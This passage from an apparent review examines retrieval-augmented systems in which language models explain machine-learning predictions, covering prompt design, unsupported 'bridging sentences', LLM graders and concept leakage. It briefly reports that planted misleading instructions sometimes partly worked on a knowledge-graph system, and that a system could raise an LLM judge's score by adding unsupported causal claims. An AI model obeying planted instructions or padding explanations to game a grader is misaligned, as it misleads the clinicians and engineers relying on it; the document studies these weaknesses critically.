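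The NEURON comparison changed the organisation, the documents and the writer together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the documents. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with no document search. Its classifier estimates how worn a cutting tool is and passes a language model a fixed record that includes the predicted state, the five most influential features and their trends. Experienced machining engineers, who did not know how each report was produced, rated the language model's reports above those from a basic fill-in template and an enhanced one. However, the enhanced template achieved most of the improvement over the basic one, so good organisation alone can raise ratings considerably.

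### Searching the model's own documentation

In *Explainable AI*, Guttikonda, Indran and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot that answers questions about a predictive model. The system may reword the user's question before turning it into an embedding, which it uses to search the project's own code, notebooks, data and documentation. They built versions for a brain tumour classifier, a loan eligibility model and a tool that estimates the cost of aircraft parts.

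These documents, unlike a clinical guideline, can be evidence about the model. A notebook may show that a loan model is a logistic regression and that credit history is one of its most important features. But this general description can't explain why the model rejected a particular applicant. If she asks the tumour chatbot's example question, "How was this classification made?", about her loan, she will get an account of how such models work. For a logistic regression, a program could calculate her answer exactly by multiplying each of her values by its weight, but Guttikonda and colleagues don't describe such a step.

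In the manufacturing version, the language model mixed up which data belonged to which of the two predictive models. Guttikonda and colleagues added documentation that spelled out the connections and report that the errors decreased, but give no count. They evaluated the generated answers by comparing them with reference answers, using one question per industry for each measure. Scores for similarity in meaning were 0.85 for healthcare, 0.79 for finance and 0.57 for manufacturing. Some questions had little to do with explaining a prediction. For example, the finance question for that measure asked which data visualisation frameworks the project had used. Guttikonda and colleagues report no user study.

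### From signals to similar patients

Doctors often reason from earlier cases, and a search program can retrieve patients as well as documents. *Multimodal PPG-Based Arrhythmia Detection* (Huh, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for abnormal heart rhythms. It uses photoplethysmography, the optical pulse measurement found in smartwatches, though the study's recordings come from surgical patients under general anaesthesia. The detector labels segments of about five heartbeats as normal, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), too slow or too fast, and marks the part that looks abnormal.

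Gemini Flash, a Google model that accepts text and images, then writes a report. Its prompt contains the detector's probabilities, a plot of the waveform with the abnormal part shaded, the patient's clinical data and heart-rate statistics, a summary of similar patients, and excerpts from European Society of Cardiology guidelines.

The search for similar patients uses an embedding of 13 clinical variables, such as age, potassium level and diabetes, and retrieves the training cases with the closest embeddings by cosine similarity. The query doesn't include the pulse waveform or the predicted rhythm, so if a patient's heart beats normally for one minute and goes into atrial fibrillation in the next, both segments retrieve the same similar patients.

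One example report states that "AF was a significant outcome in 45.6% of similar instances". These "instances" are presumably segments rather than patients, because the training set has only 22 patients and no fraction of 22 or fewer patients rounds to 45.6%. All segments from one patient share the same clinical variables and therefore the same embedding, so the figure may come from only three or four patients even though it appears to cover many.

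Even a sound figure would describe other patients' rhythms, so it would not show that the detector used the clinical variables for this segment. The detector does receive them as inputs, and adding them to a basic version raised its accuracy from 82.5% to 85.4%, but that is an average over the test set. The prompt contains no attribution showing which inputs influenced this prediction. The shaded part of the waveform is another output of the same network, though it is easy to mistake for an attribution. It marks where the detector predicts an abnormal rhythm but does not show what led to the label.

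Gemini also analyzes the plot, and the system offers a separate report based on that image alone. If Gemini describes an irregular pause between beats, that is its own interpretation of the waveform, and the detector may have responded to something else.

In some systems, the retrieved cases help produce the prediction. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) describes a language model that receives similar past cases before it locates a fault in a vehicle test. A researcher could remove one of those cases, run the model again and see whether the diagnosis changes. In Huh and colleagues' system, removing a similar patient from the search could change the report but not the predicted rhythm.

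Huh and colleagues describe how their system finds patients but not how it selects guideline excerpts. The prompt instructs Gemini to cite only the guideline statements provided, which helps only if those statements are relevant.

Their evaluation, like Tokatlı's, covers the predictions. On 386 segments from five patients, the detector's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 86.3% for a simpler network. Only six segments showed a fast rhythm. The detector recognised one and labelled three as atrial fibrillation. No cardiologists formally assessed the reports, so there is no evidence on whether a report would help a doctor notice those errors or make the wrong label more convincing.

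### From a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of two items (nodes) and a named relation (an edge) between them. For example, a triple might record that a certain random forest "was trained on" a certain dataset. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) built a graph for a robot arm that places screws into holes at different angles. Several predictive models estimate whether a placement will succeed. The graph links these models to their datasets, tasks and hardware, and to explanations that include Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates.

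A language model (GPT-4o) decides which part of the graph to read. In an example from Bayer and colleagues, a user asks which tasks a dataset from September 2024 influences.

1. **Choose a class.** The program shows GPT-4o the types of node in the graph, along with the question. GPT-4o chooses "Dataset". If it finds no suitable class, the program tries again with a simpler request.
2. **Choose a starting node.** GPT-4o picks the individual dataset that matches the question.
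3. **Expand.** The program retrieves the facts attached to that node and returns them to GPT-4o, which either requests more or replies with a stop word. The loop also ends when a request brings back nothing new.

In the example, the search leads from the dataset to the task of placing screws, and GPT-4o correctly answers that this is the only task involved. Many graph systems have the language model write a query in a formal language, but Bayer and colleagues avoided this because the queries add another source of error. Their method still depends on GPT-4o's judgement. If it picks the wrong class in step 1, the search starts in the wrong place, and if it stops the search too early, the answer will lack facts it needs. The program keeps a list of the nodes it visited, so an engineer can check which facts were available for an answer.

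The abstract reports 33 questions, but the evaluation describes eight rated answers for each of two roles, developer and factory worker, and a separate set of 24 stress-test questions. That makes 32 questions if the two roles shared the same eight and 40 if they did not.

Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and understandability, structure, and length. The ratings were mostly middling to high, and those for the worker role varied more. The same AI professionals rated the answers for both roles, so the worker ratings are weak evidence of what factory workers would find useful.

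Bayer and colleagues checked every answer for factual correctness before the raters saw it, so that the ratings would concern only presentation. This is a reasonable way to study writing quality, but it means high ratings are not evidence of accuracy. Although the abstract lists accuracy among the measures, the paper does not report an accuracy rate or how many answers, if any, failed the check.

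The stress tests come closer to testing accuracy, although Bayer and colleagues describe the results in words and give no pass rates. The system corrected most false premises and rejected questions clearly about another field. It did well on questions that connected several tasks, models and datasets when the graph contained the necessary facts. It did worse with vague questions, where it guessed what the user meant instead of asking. It also often offered guidance for actions it could not carry out. Instructions planted in a question to mislead it sometimes partly worked.

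A problem particular to graphs is that a system can treat missing links as evidence. When asked which task was easier, the system chose picking up screws over placing them. One reason it gave was that the graph linked four types of model to placing screws and none to picking them up. But the missing links may only mean that nobody had built a model for picking up screws, or that nobody had added it to the graph. Bayer and colleagues note that the answer assumes the graph's structure reflects how difficult the tasks are.

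### Edges compared with similarity matches

Suppose a model predicts that the robot will fail to place a screw, and the angle of the hole has the largest Shapley value. A similarity search of the robot's manuals for "hole angle" might return a section on drilling angled holes, with a score of 0.81. The score doesn't show how the section relates to placing screws. An engineer who notices the wrong match has no entry to correct. She can raise the similarity threshold or change the embedding model, but either change could alter many other matches.

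In a graph, the link might be a "makes harder" edge from steep hole angle to screw placement. The engineer can check this relation and, if it is wrong, delete it so that later searches no longer retrieve it. An edge can also record distinctions that similar wording hides. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) argues that retrieval based on general language similarity misses concepts specific to a manufacturing system and the order of its processes. "Screw loose before tightening" and "screw loose after tightening" differ by one word, but only the second describes a fault.

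The disadvantage of a graph is that someone has to enter each edge correctly and keep it up to date. A hospital can add a new guideline to a similarity search in minutes, but turning it into edges requires an expert or another program that can make mistakes. The system also returns a wrong edge without a low score that could help users notice the error. If engineers retrain a model but leave its old Shapley values in the graph, the system will give a precise explanation of a model that is no longer in use.

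Unlike a document, an edge may also give a user a claim with no source to check. Bayer and colleagues describe no field for who entered a fact or what evidence supports it. The rows in the NEURON table name their sources, and a graph could store references in the same way.

A graph can also use different types of edge to separate facts about the domain, such as the claim about screws that "a steep angle makes placement harder", from evidence about the model, such as a stored Shapley value. The language model can still mix the two, for example by writing that "the model predicted failure because steep angles make placement harder".

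| Design | Query | What is searched | Record of the link | What was evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HepDecide (Tokatlı) | Not defined | Liver guidelines and other reference texts | None for individual measurements | Predictions only |
| NEURON (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | Feature name, stay identifier | Hand-made table, medical terminology, patient's notes | Table row with threshold and papers | Predictions; narratives, by a language-model judge |
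| Model chatbot (Guttikonda and colleagues) | User's question | Project's code, notebooks, data and documentation | Similarity ranking | Answers to single example questions |
| Arrhythmia detector (Huh and colleagues) | 13 clinical variables | Training patients; choice of guideline excerpts not described | Summary of similar cases | Predictions only |
| Knowledge graph (Bayer and colleagues) | User's question, then a class and starting node | Linked facts about models, datasets, tasks and Shapley values | Named edges and list of visited nodes | Presentation of pre-checked answers; 24 stress-test questions |

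## How does the language model turn retrieved material into an explanation?

A program puts the retrieved passages into a prompt together with the prediction and the evidence behind it. A language model drafts an explanation from this prompt, and some systems check or revise the draft before anyone reads it.

### What goes into the prompt

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes a typical prompt for turning SHAP values into prose explanations of decisions such as a refused loan, though its system has no document search. The prompt describes the dataset, explains what a SHAP value means and lists the applicant's details beside the averages for accepted applicants. It also gives the predicted probability, the threshold for refusal, the three features with the largest SHAP values, and instructions on content and style. The averages let the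 language model write, for example, that a 48-month loan is long compared with the average of about 18 months among accepted applicants.

A system with document search adds the retrieved passages to the prompt. If each passage has a number, the language model can cite it, and a reader or a program can look up the citation. The prompt also needs a rule for claims that no passage supports. In *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026), the prompt for explaining a diabetes prediction has no such rule. It tells the language model to use "any relevant medical background knowledge", so the model can write a sentence from memory, and a doctor may not be able to tell it from one based on a document.

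The NEURON prompt separates its sources into five labelled blocks: the features that drove the prediction, the patient's measurements, the medical terminology, the table of thresholds and the clinical notes. Ordinary Python code writes the text about the features and measurements, which lowers the risk of a wrong number or direction. The prompt also forbids the language model to mention SHAP, attributions or the model's internal mechanics. This makes the text easier to read, but it removes the words a doctor would use to identify which sentences are about the model.

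### Three kinds of sentence

Suppose a system has to explain the pneumonia prediction from the earlier worked example, in which consolidation contributed 2.7 to the classifier's pneumonia total. A short prompt might look like this:

For example, a language model might be asked to explain a classifier's output to a doctor in three sentences. The prompt gives the prediction (pneumonia, 68%) and each finding's contribution to the pneumonia total (consolidation +2.7, ground-glass opacity +0.2, clear lung fields −0.2). It also includes two retrieved passages. The first, from a hospital guideline, states that pneumonia often appears on a chest X-ray as consolidation and that bleeding into the lung can look the same. The second, from a vaccination leaflet, states that older adults should have a pneumonia vaccine. The model must cite a passage for every medical claim and leave out any claim that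 no passage supports.

The language model might reply:

> The classifier gave pneumonia a score of 68%, and its consolidation score contributed most. Consolidation is a common sign of pneumonia on a chest X-ray (Passage 1). The classifier predicted pneumonia because consolidation is a recognised sign of the disease (Passage 1).

The reply follows the rules as far as a quick check can tell. It ignores the vaccination leaflet, and every medical claim has a citation. But its three sentences need different evidence:

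| Sentence | Kind | Evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier gave pneumonia 68%, and its consolidation score contributed most. | Report of the model's record | The prediction and the contributions |
| Consolidation is a common sign of pneumonia. | Claim about the domain | Passage 1 |
| The classifier predicted pneumonia because consolidation is a recognised sign. | Bridging sentence | None |

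A bridging sentence gives a fact about the domain as the reason for the model's behaviour. In this example, the record shows that the classifier multiplied a consolidation score of 0.9 by a weight of 3.0, but not why training produced that weight. The classifier never received the guideline, and Passage 1 doesn't mention the classifier, so a careful reader of the passage alone would not accept the bridging sentence.

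The bridging sentence could also be false even if the record and the passage are both correct. For example, the score named "consolidation" might respond to breathing tubes instead. To support the sentence, researchers would need evidence about the classifier, such as a test on films that show consolidation without a tube and films that show a tube without consolidation.

A version that claims only what is known would be:

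> The classifier gave pneumonia a score of 68%, and its consolidation score contributed most. Consolidation is a common sign of pneumonia, although bleeding into the lung can look the same (Passage 1). The guideline and the classifier both link consolidation to pneumonia, but that does not show why the classifier gives consolidation so much weight.

The new wording keeps the phrase "consolidation score" because the record contains only a number with that name. A system could also ask the language model to label each sentence as record or domain, and a program could send back any sentence that needs both labels.

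NEURON separates the sources in its prompt but combines them in a final paragraph, the "integrated interpretation". In the published example, this paragraph begins with the claim that the patient has "multiple risk factors that collectively elevate their mortality risk". This could mean that the features raised the model's prediction, or that doctors know these conditions to be dangerous. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that it was hard to constrain the final paragraph and keep it useful to clinicians.

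### When the added reason is wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, employment and education, and checked whether each narrative correctly presented the three main features as counting for or against the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the narrative presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable prediction.

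Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods" because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In a dataset on staff turnover, having one to five years of work experience always pushed the prediction towards the favourable outcome. GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed the direction of this effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. That may be true of employees, but it misdescribes how work experience affected the predictive model's output.

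Other errors arose when the prompt contained no obvious reason for the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three listed features pushed towards passing, although the student had crossed the threshold for remedial classes. Two of the language models described some of these strengths as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The prompt probably contributed to this, since the language model had to explain an unfavourable decision using three favourable features. A better prompt could include the features with the largest effects in each direction, or let the language model state that the listed features do not account for the decision.

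Document search could make a plausible but false explanation more convincing. For example, a search for work experience and staff turnover might well find a paper showing that less experienced employees leave more often. The language model could cite that paper accurately and still describe the opposite of what the prediction model does.

Stronger language models make fewer of these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed 3% of the favourable features, while the two smallest models misdescribed more than half. But these figures cover only the direction of each feature's effect, so a narrative that gave the right direction with an invented reason would count as correct.

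### One writer or several

The simplest systems send one prompt to one language model. Others divide the work, as CBM-RAG does. Miyaji and Corrêa (2025), in *Enhancing ML Explainability with Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a system with five agents to explain predictions of income from US census data:

1. A planner decides what information to look for and where.
2. A web researcher searches the internet and summarises what it finds.
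3. A document researcher retrieves the five best-matching passages from a fixed collection and summarises them.
4. A writer merges the two summaries and removes repetition.
5. An explainer combines the merged summary with the SHAP or LIME output. (LIME estimates each feature's effect by fitting a simple model to the predictive model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input.)

Two language models summarise each source, one after the other, before the explainer starts. The summaries can easily omit a qualification in the original page, and the explainer has no original passage to compare its sentences with. No agent checks the final draft. The fixed collection covers machine learning, explainable AI and the census dataset, so outside knowledge about what affects people's incomes would have to come mostly from the web.

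Miyaji and Corrêa explained 100 predictions with three versions of the system, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Version | Soundness | Fluency | Completeness | Context-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 4.96 | 4.98 | 4.99 | 4.64 |
| Documents only | 4.94 | 4.99 | 4.98 | 4.86 |
| Documents and web | 4.97 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 4.96 |

Retrieval improved only the context-awareness score. The other scores were already close to 5 and had almost no room to rise. Miyaji and Corrêa conclude that the retrieved information makes the explanations more "causally grounded", but their scoring rules don't test this. An explanation earns the top score for context-awareness if it adds "further explanations of what may cause a specific contribution". Bridging sentences do this, so a system could raise its score by writing more of them, even without evidence for the causes.

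The judge was o3-mini, which also wrote the explanations, and language models tend to favour text from their own family. Its scores correlated well with a human expert's (0.83), which is some reassurance, but there was only one expert, who used the same scoring rules.

### Checking the draft

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, December 2024) separates writing an explanation from checking it. The narrator, GPT-4o, turns SHAP values into prose, such as a statement that a living area of 2,090 square feet adds about $16,400 to a house's predicted price. A second set of prompts to GPT-4o, called the grader, scores the text for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and a formula scores its length. If the score is too low, the system can hide the text and show the ordinary SHAP chart instead. Explingo doesn't search documents, so its accuracy score measures only whether the text matches the SHAP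 values.

The grader's scores matched human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives for accuracy, and on 96% of another 50 for completeness. These figures are probably too high, because Zytek and colleagues had adjusted the grader's prompts using the same narratives until agreement reached at least 95%.

They also found a trade-off between style and accuracy. Without sample narratives, the narrator's average accuracy was 4 out of 4, but its texts were long and didn't match the desired style. Adding one handwritten sample made the texts shorter and closer to that style, but lowered accuracy to 3.3. The best overall result came from combining one handwritten sample with three machine-written samples that the grader had already approved, with an average accuracy of 3.8.

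The grader also made mistakes. It gave zero for accuracy to every narrative in one set about computer files, possibly because the texts used phrases such as "large total size" and the grader had no typical size for comparison. It also rejected a narrative that correctly reported that a mushroom's lack of odour had pushed the prediction towards "poisonous". Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o cautious about mushrooms. The grader may instead have judged the sentence by what sounded right, as GPT-4o mini did with work experience.

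*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) notes that language-model judges are worse at verifying numbers than at judging broad qualities. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* uses ordinary code to compare each narrative with the SHAP table, and a narrator then corrects any mismatches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 out of 100 to 6, then to 3.

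Adding more agents didn't improve this result. When a critic also told the narrator how to fix each error, 9 narratives still had errors at the end. When another agent suggested changes to improve the flow, the narratives became less accurate about the features' order of importance on four of the five datasets, presumably because some of its edits moved features around.

A bridging sentence can pass both this check and a similar one against the passages, because it names the right feature and cites a passage that mentions it. Finding out whether the language model used the passage requires a different test.

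### Explanations written without the model's record

Mannocci and colleagues' system predicts diabetes with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. A second component, MedRAG, searches medical reference articles and passes what it finds to the language model Mixtral. The system uses this component in three ways:

- **Context explanation:** Mixtral receives the patient's data, the forest's prediction and the LIME values, and explains the prediction.
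- **Independent classification:** Mixtral receives only the patient's data, makes its own diagnosis and explains it.
- **Question and answer:** Mixtral receives everything in the context explanation prompt plus a question from the doctor.

The question-and-answer mode could be valuable because a doctor could ask about the exact point she doubts. Mannocci and colleagues publish its prompt but no example conversation or evaluation.

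A selector then determines what the doctor sees. In the tested version, it shows the explanation from the independent classification if Mixtral's diagnosis matches the forest's. Mixtral wrote that explanation without the forest's prediction or the LIME values, so it can't be a report of how the forest worked. Mixtral is also prompted to rank the important features and give the "rules" behind the decision. A doctor could easily mistake these for the forest's own ranking and rules.

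Matching diagnoses are weaker evidence than they may seem. The forest was right for 75% of test patients and Mixtral for 71%, and the two agreed for 82%, so both were right for about 64% and both wrong for about 18%. Roughly one in five of the explanations that pass the selector would therefore support a wrong diagnosis.

The published example concerns a 36-year-old patient with a glucose reading of 187. Mixtral's explanation states that the documents "do not give specific criteria for diagnosing diabetes" and then lists four of them as relevant, including one titled "Mean". It gives 70 to 99 as the normal range and 110 to 125 as prediabetes, without citing a document for either, and concludes that 187 means diabetes. But those are fasting ranges, and the glucose values in this dataset come from a test two hours after a sugary drink. On the usual two-hour scale, 187 falls in the prediabetes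 range of 140 to 199, and diabetes starts at 200.

The diagnosis of diabetes was correct, but the reason for it was wrong. Mannocci and colleagues describe the explanation as consistent with LIME, which is true in that glucose had the largest LIME value. They present the experiments as preliminary. They evaluated only the accuracy of the diagnoses, and no clinicians assessed the explanations.

*SHIELD* (Alili, McKane and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no document search. A classifier based on the language model RadBERT reads cancer patients' radiology reports and predicts whether each patient needs no referral to a bone cancer specialist, an ordinary referral, or an urgent one because of fracture risk. It classified 90% of 84 test reports correctly. A separate language model, Llama 3.1, then writes a rationale from the report and the predicted class.

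The wording of Llama's prompt depends on the predicted class. For "No Referral", the prompt calls for findings that would support not referring the patient. For the urgent class, it calls for findings that suggest an emergency. Llama is therefore prompted to justify the classifier's prediction whether or not it is correct. The classifier labelled 5 of the 18 urgent test reports as ordinary referrals. For those patients, the prompt would call only for reasons to make a referral and would not mention fracture risk.

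Alili and colleagues state that the rationales are not meant to explain the classifier's internal mechanics. They wanted to find out whether the rationales match how clinicians reason. However, in one figure caption they describe the text as outlining the "clinical reasoning that led to the initial classification", a claim they avoid elsewhere.

One advantage of the rationales over explanations based on guidelines is that Llama quotes phrases from the report RadBERT classified, so RadBERT could at least have used those phrases. A researcher could delete "pathological fracture" from a report and rerun the classifier to see whether the class changes.

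Alili and colleagues compared the terms in Llama's rationales with a list from an orthopaedic specialist. The specialist supplied 74 terms, the rationales contained 199, and 13 appeared in both. Many of the remaining terms had similar embeddings, but similar embeddings don't always mean the same thing. For example, "femoral head" and "femur" had a similarity of 0.94, though the femoral head is only part of the femur. Even a perfect match with the specialist's terms would be evidence only about Llama, because RadBERT could have based its decision on something else in the report.

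## How can a concept be linked to the wrong document?

A concept can be linked to the wrong document if its name is misleading or the query leaves out something important about the patient. If the predictive model got the diagnosis wrong, even a well-run search can return sound passages about a disease the patient doesn't have.

### The name doesn't fit the score

The last layer of a concept bottleneck model will use any information in a concept score, whether or not it has to do with the concept. Researchers call the extra information leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, as:

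I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it and Y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A "consolidation" score leaks if it contains more information about the label than a perfect record of consolidation would. In the earlier breathing-tube example, a score that rose with both tubes and consolidation could predict pneumonia better than consolidation alone, but the search program would still look for documents about consolidation.

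*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts the label "male" by encoding a basketball team's name in the concept "young". Leakage like this doesn't directly reduce accuracy, so it is hard to detect.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how little the names can matter. They replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", or with terms from an article on Roman law. Accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes, stayed above 85%. The reason is algebraic. If one linear layer turns the image features f(x) into concept scores and a second turns the scores into labels, the output is:

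W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)

The two layers have weights W_c and W_f, whose product is W. With enough concepts, the last layer can compensate for almost any choice of them, and the model behaves like an ordinary linear classifier. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the concept layer, using random strings as concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

The result may not carry over to CBM-RAG, which uses 60 descriptors instead of 2,500 random strings and takes a maximum over parts of the image, a non-linear step.

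Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that a designer can run before training. For each image, it turns the 100 strongest concept activations into probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches 4.61 when none do. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts scored 3.66 and Roman law terms 4.50. The gap was much smaller on photographs of birds, where real bird attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law terms 4.49. Chest X-rays also look much alike, so the check might separate good concepts from bad ones only weakly on them.

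The bird photographs come from CUB, the standard test set for concept bottleneck models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on human annotators' records of each bird's attributes. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas published concept models exceed 70%. The annotations contain mistakes, so a model using only the named concepts could score above 37.5%, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the published models use something else as well.

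A concept can be linked to the wrong document partly because of how researchers prepare the training labels. In the usual version of CUB, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's tail is out of view. To get "red tail" right on a photograph that shows only the head, a model has to recognise the species from the head. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each score from a small patch of the image, so they could see where the evidence came from. The strongest evidence for a body concept was near the correct body part only 18% of the time with the shared labels, compared with 46% with labels made for each photograph. A medical dataset would have the same problem if its creators gave every pneumonia film the same list of findings.

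They also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. A concept embedding model passes a longer hidden vector to the last layer along with each concept score. In this model, blurring lowered the concept score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A search based on those scores would have returned nearly the same passages before and after the blurring, even when the prediction changed.

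Researchers can measure leakage, but a low score isn't always a good sign. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a score for the average extra information about the label in a model's concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of this kind for four designs. The score was 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.10 for a concept embedding model and 0.11 for a probabilistic version. The fourth design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

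Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage may be necessary for good accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. This is a fair point about prediction, but leakage doesn't help a search that uses the concepts' names.

A suitable concept name can reveal a model's shortcut. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the model's top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. A doctor seeing that name would know that the model was detecting signs of treatment.

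### The query leaves out the patient

A query made from a concept's name is only a few words long. Suppose the X-ray is of a four-year-old with a mild infection. The query "consolidation in pneumonia" contains neither the patient's age nor the severity of the infection, so the search may return a passage about adults in intensive care.

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that check medical claims against retrieved passages. One failure it lists is using evidence about the general population when the claim concerns a specific group, such as children or pregnant women. In another example, the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, and the passage gives a dose of 5–10 mg per kilogram. That passage allows 350 to 700 mg for a 70 kg adult but only 75 to 150 mg for a 15 kg child. Without the patient's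 weight, it is impossible to tell whether the passage supports the claim.

A query can lose a negation even more easily. If a film shows no consolidation, its absence may greatly lower the pneumonia score, and SHAP will then give consolidation a large negative value. A program that ranks features by the absolute size of their SHAP values and puts the top feature's name in the query will search for "consolidation" and find passages about films that show it.

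Adding the word "no" to the query is an unreliable fix. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* that embedding-based search does worse on queries that contain negation. *NAST* (2026) tested seven medical image-and-text models on choosing the right caption for an image, and all seven did worse when the captions used negation. Further training helped in *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), improving retrieval accuracy for negated prompts by nearly 15%, with a small loss on prompts without negation.

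A model can also miss context when the search has found the right document. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a test in which language models received the correct guideline. In one case, a woman's blood counts were still worsening 72 hours after a caesarean. Under the guideline, a decline that continues beyond 72 hours rules out the usual form of HELLP syndrome, a complication of pregnancy, and points to leukaemia instead. Prominent details in a patient's story can lead a model to ignore such a rule. Models made errors with subgroups, cut-offs and contraindications at a rate of 0.82% when given the relevant excerpt and 1.99% when given the whole guideline. Both rates are low, so finding the right excerpt is probably the harder part.

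### The passage makes a different claim

Consider two sentences that a search for "consolidation" and "pneumonia" could easily return: "Consolidation suggests pneumonia" and "Absence of consolidation does not exclude pneumonia". Both can be true. With invented figures for 1,000 patients who have a cough:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation on the film | 140 | 40 |
| No consolidation on the film | 60 | 760 |

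Of the 180 patients with consolidation, 78% have pneumonia, so consolidation suggests pneumonia. But 60 of the 200 patients with pneumonia have no consolidation, so a clear film doesn't rule out pneumonia.

Now suppose the classifier labels a film "normal", and the explanation reads "The film shows no consolidation, so the patient does not have pneumonia". The language model might cite the sentence "Consolidation suggests pneumonia". This sentence shares both key words with the explanation but doesn't support it, because it concerns patients who do have consolidation. The other sentence contradicts the explanation. Both sentences use much the same words, so a similarity score may barely distinguish them.

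Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, tried to find papers that contradict a given claim. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct paper is always at the top of the list and 0.5 if it is always second. Their more elaborate embedding-based methods scored 0.023, equivalent to the first correct paper always being around 43rd, because the embeddings of a finding and its denial were too similar to separate. A simpler method, BM25, ranks documents by the exact words they share with the query, so it can pick up phrases such as "no evidence of". Their system built on BM25 scored 0.750 on contradictions. The 0.023 score applies to their particular embedding-based methods, not to embedding search in general.

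Sometimes a passage is on the right topic but makes no relevant claim. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) created such passages by deleting the sentence that contained the answer. If a language model can't answer from its training, the correct response is that the information is missing. Models of different sizes and designs scored lowest on altered documents, though that score also covers passages that had only been reworded.

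### The right document isn't in the collection

Suppose a hospital's collection contains only pneumonia documents, and the concept is "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (one side of the diaphragm sits too high). A search that always returns a fixed number of passages might then return a page of breathing exercises that mentions the diaphragm.

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, measured how often this kind of gap occurs in searches of PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. The search succeeded for 87% of 1,752 health claims. But among claims with a known source paper, that paper was in the top ten results only 22.4% of the time. It ranked first 20.5% of the time, so reading the next nine abstracts would rarely have helped.

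Huang and colleagues compared datasets by how much of the necessary evidence their collection of 30.3 million passages contained. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that are flagged. For two sets of scientific claims, the collection held about 81% to 90% of the needed passages, and F1 was about 0.7. For MedExpert, a set of 540 answers to medical questions in which clinicians marked the errors, nothing guaranteed that the evidence existed, and F1 was below 0.1. The datasets differ in other ways too, so missing documents probably don't account for the whole drop.

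A better search can make it harder to notice when a passage is related to a claim but doesn't support it. On a smaller, double-checked part of MedExpert, Huang and colleagues replaced a medical search model with a stronger general one and had GPT-5.4 judge the claims against the results. The share of claims judged "no evidence" fell from 26% to 8%, and the share judged "supported" rose from 65% to 78%. But the system still identified only 26% of the errors that clinicians had marked, up from 20%. Some of the new support was presumably genuine, but the rest may have come from passages that were close enough to the claims to look like support.

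Besides setting a similarity threshold, a designer can write a prompt that allows the language model to answer that no document matches. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), which concerns the UK's NICE guidelines, includes such a prompt for language models without document search, with a fixed reply for cases where no relevant guideline is available. In a system with document search, this rule works only if the language model can recognise when a retrieved document is similar to the concept but not about it.

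### The search follows the prediction

The label from CBM-RAG's classifier determines which documents the program searches, and the classifier was 81% accurate. Suppose it labels a COVID-19 patient's film "pneumonia". If the program then searches only the pneumonia documents, it may find a passage explaining that consolidation is a common sign of pneumonia. The passage is accurate, and the film may well show consolidation, so nothing in the report will give the doctor a reason to suspect COVID-19.

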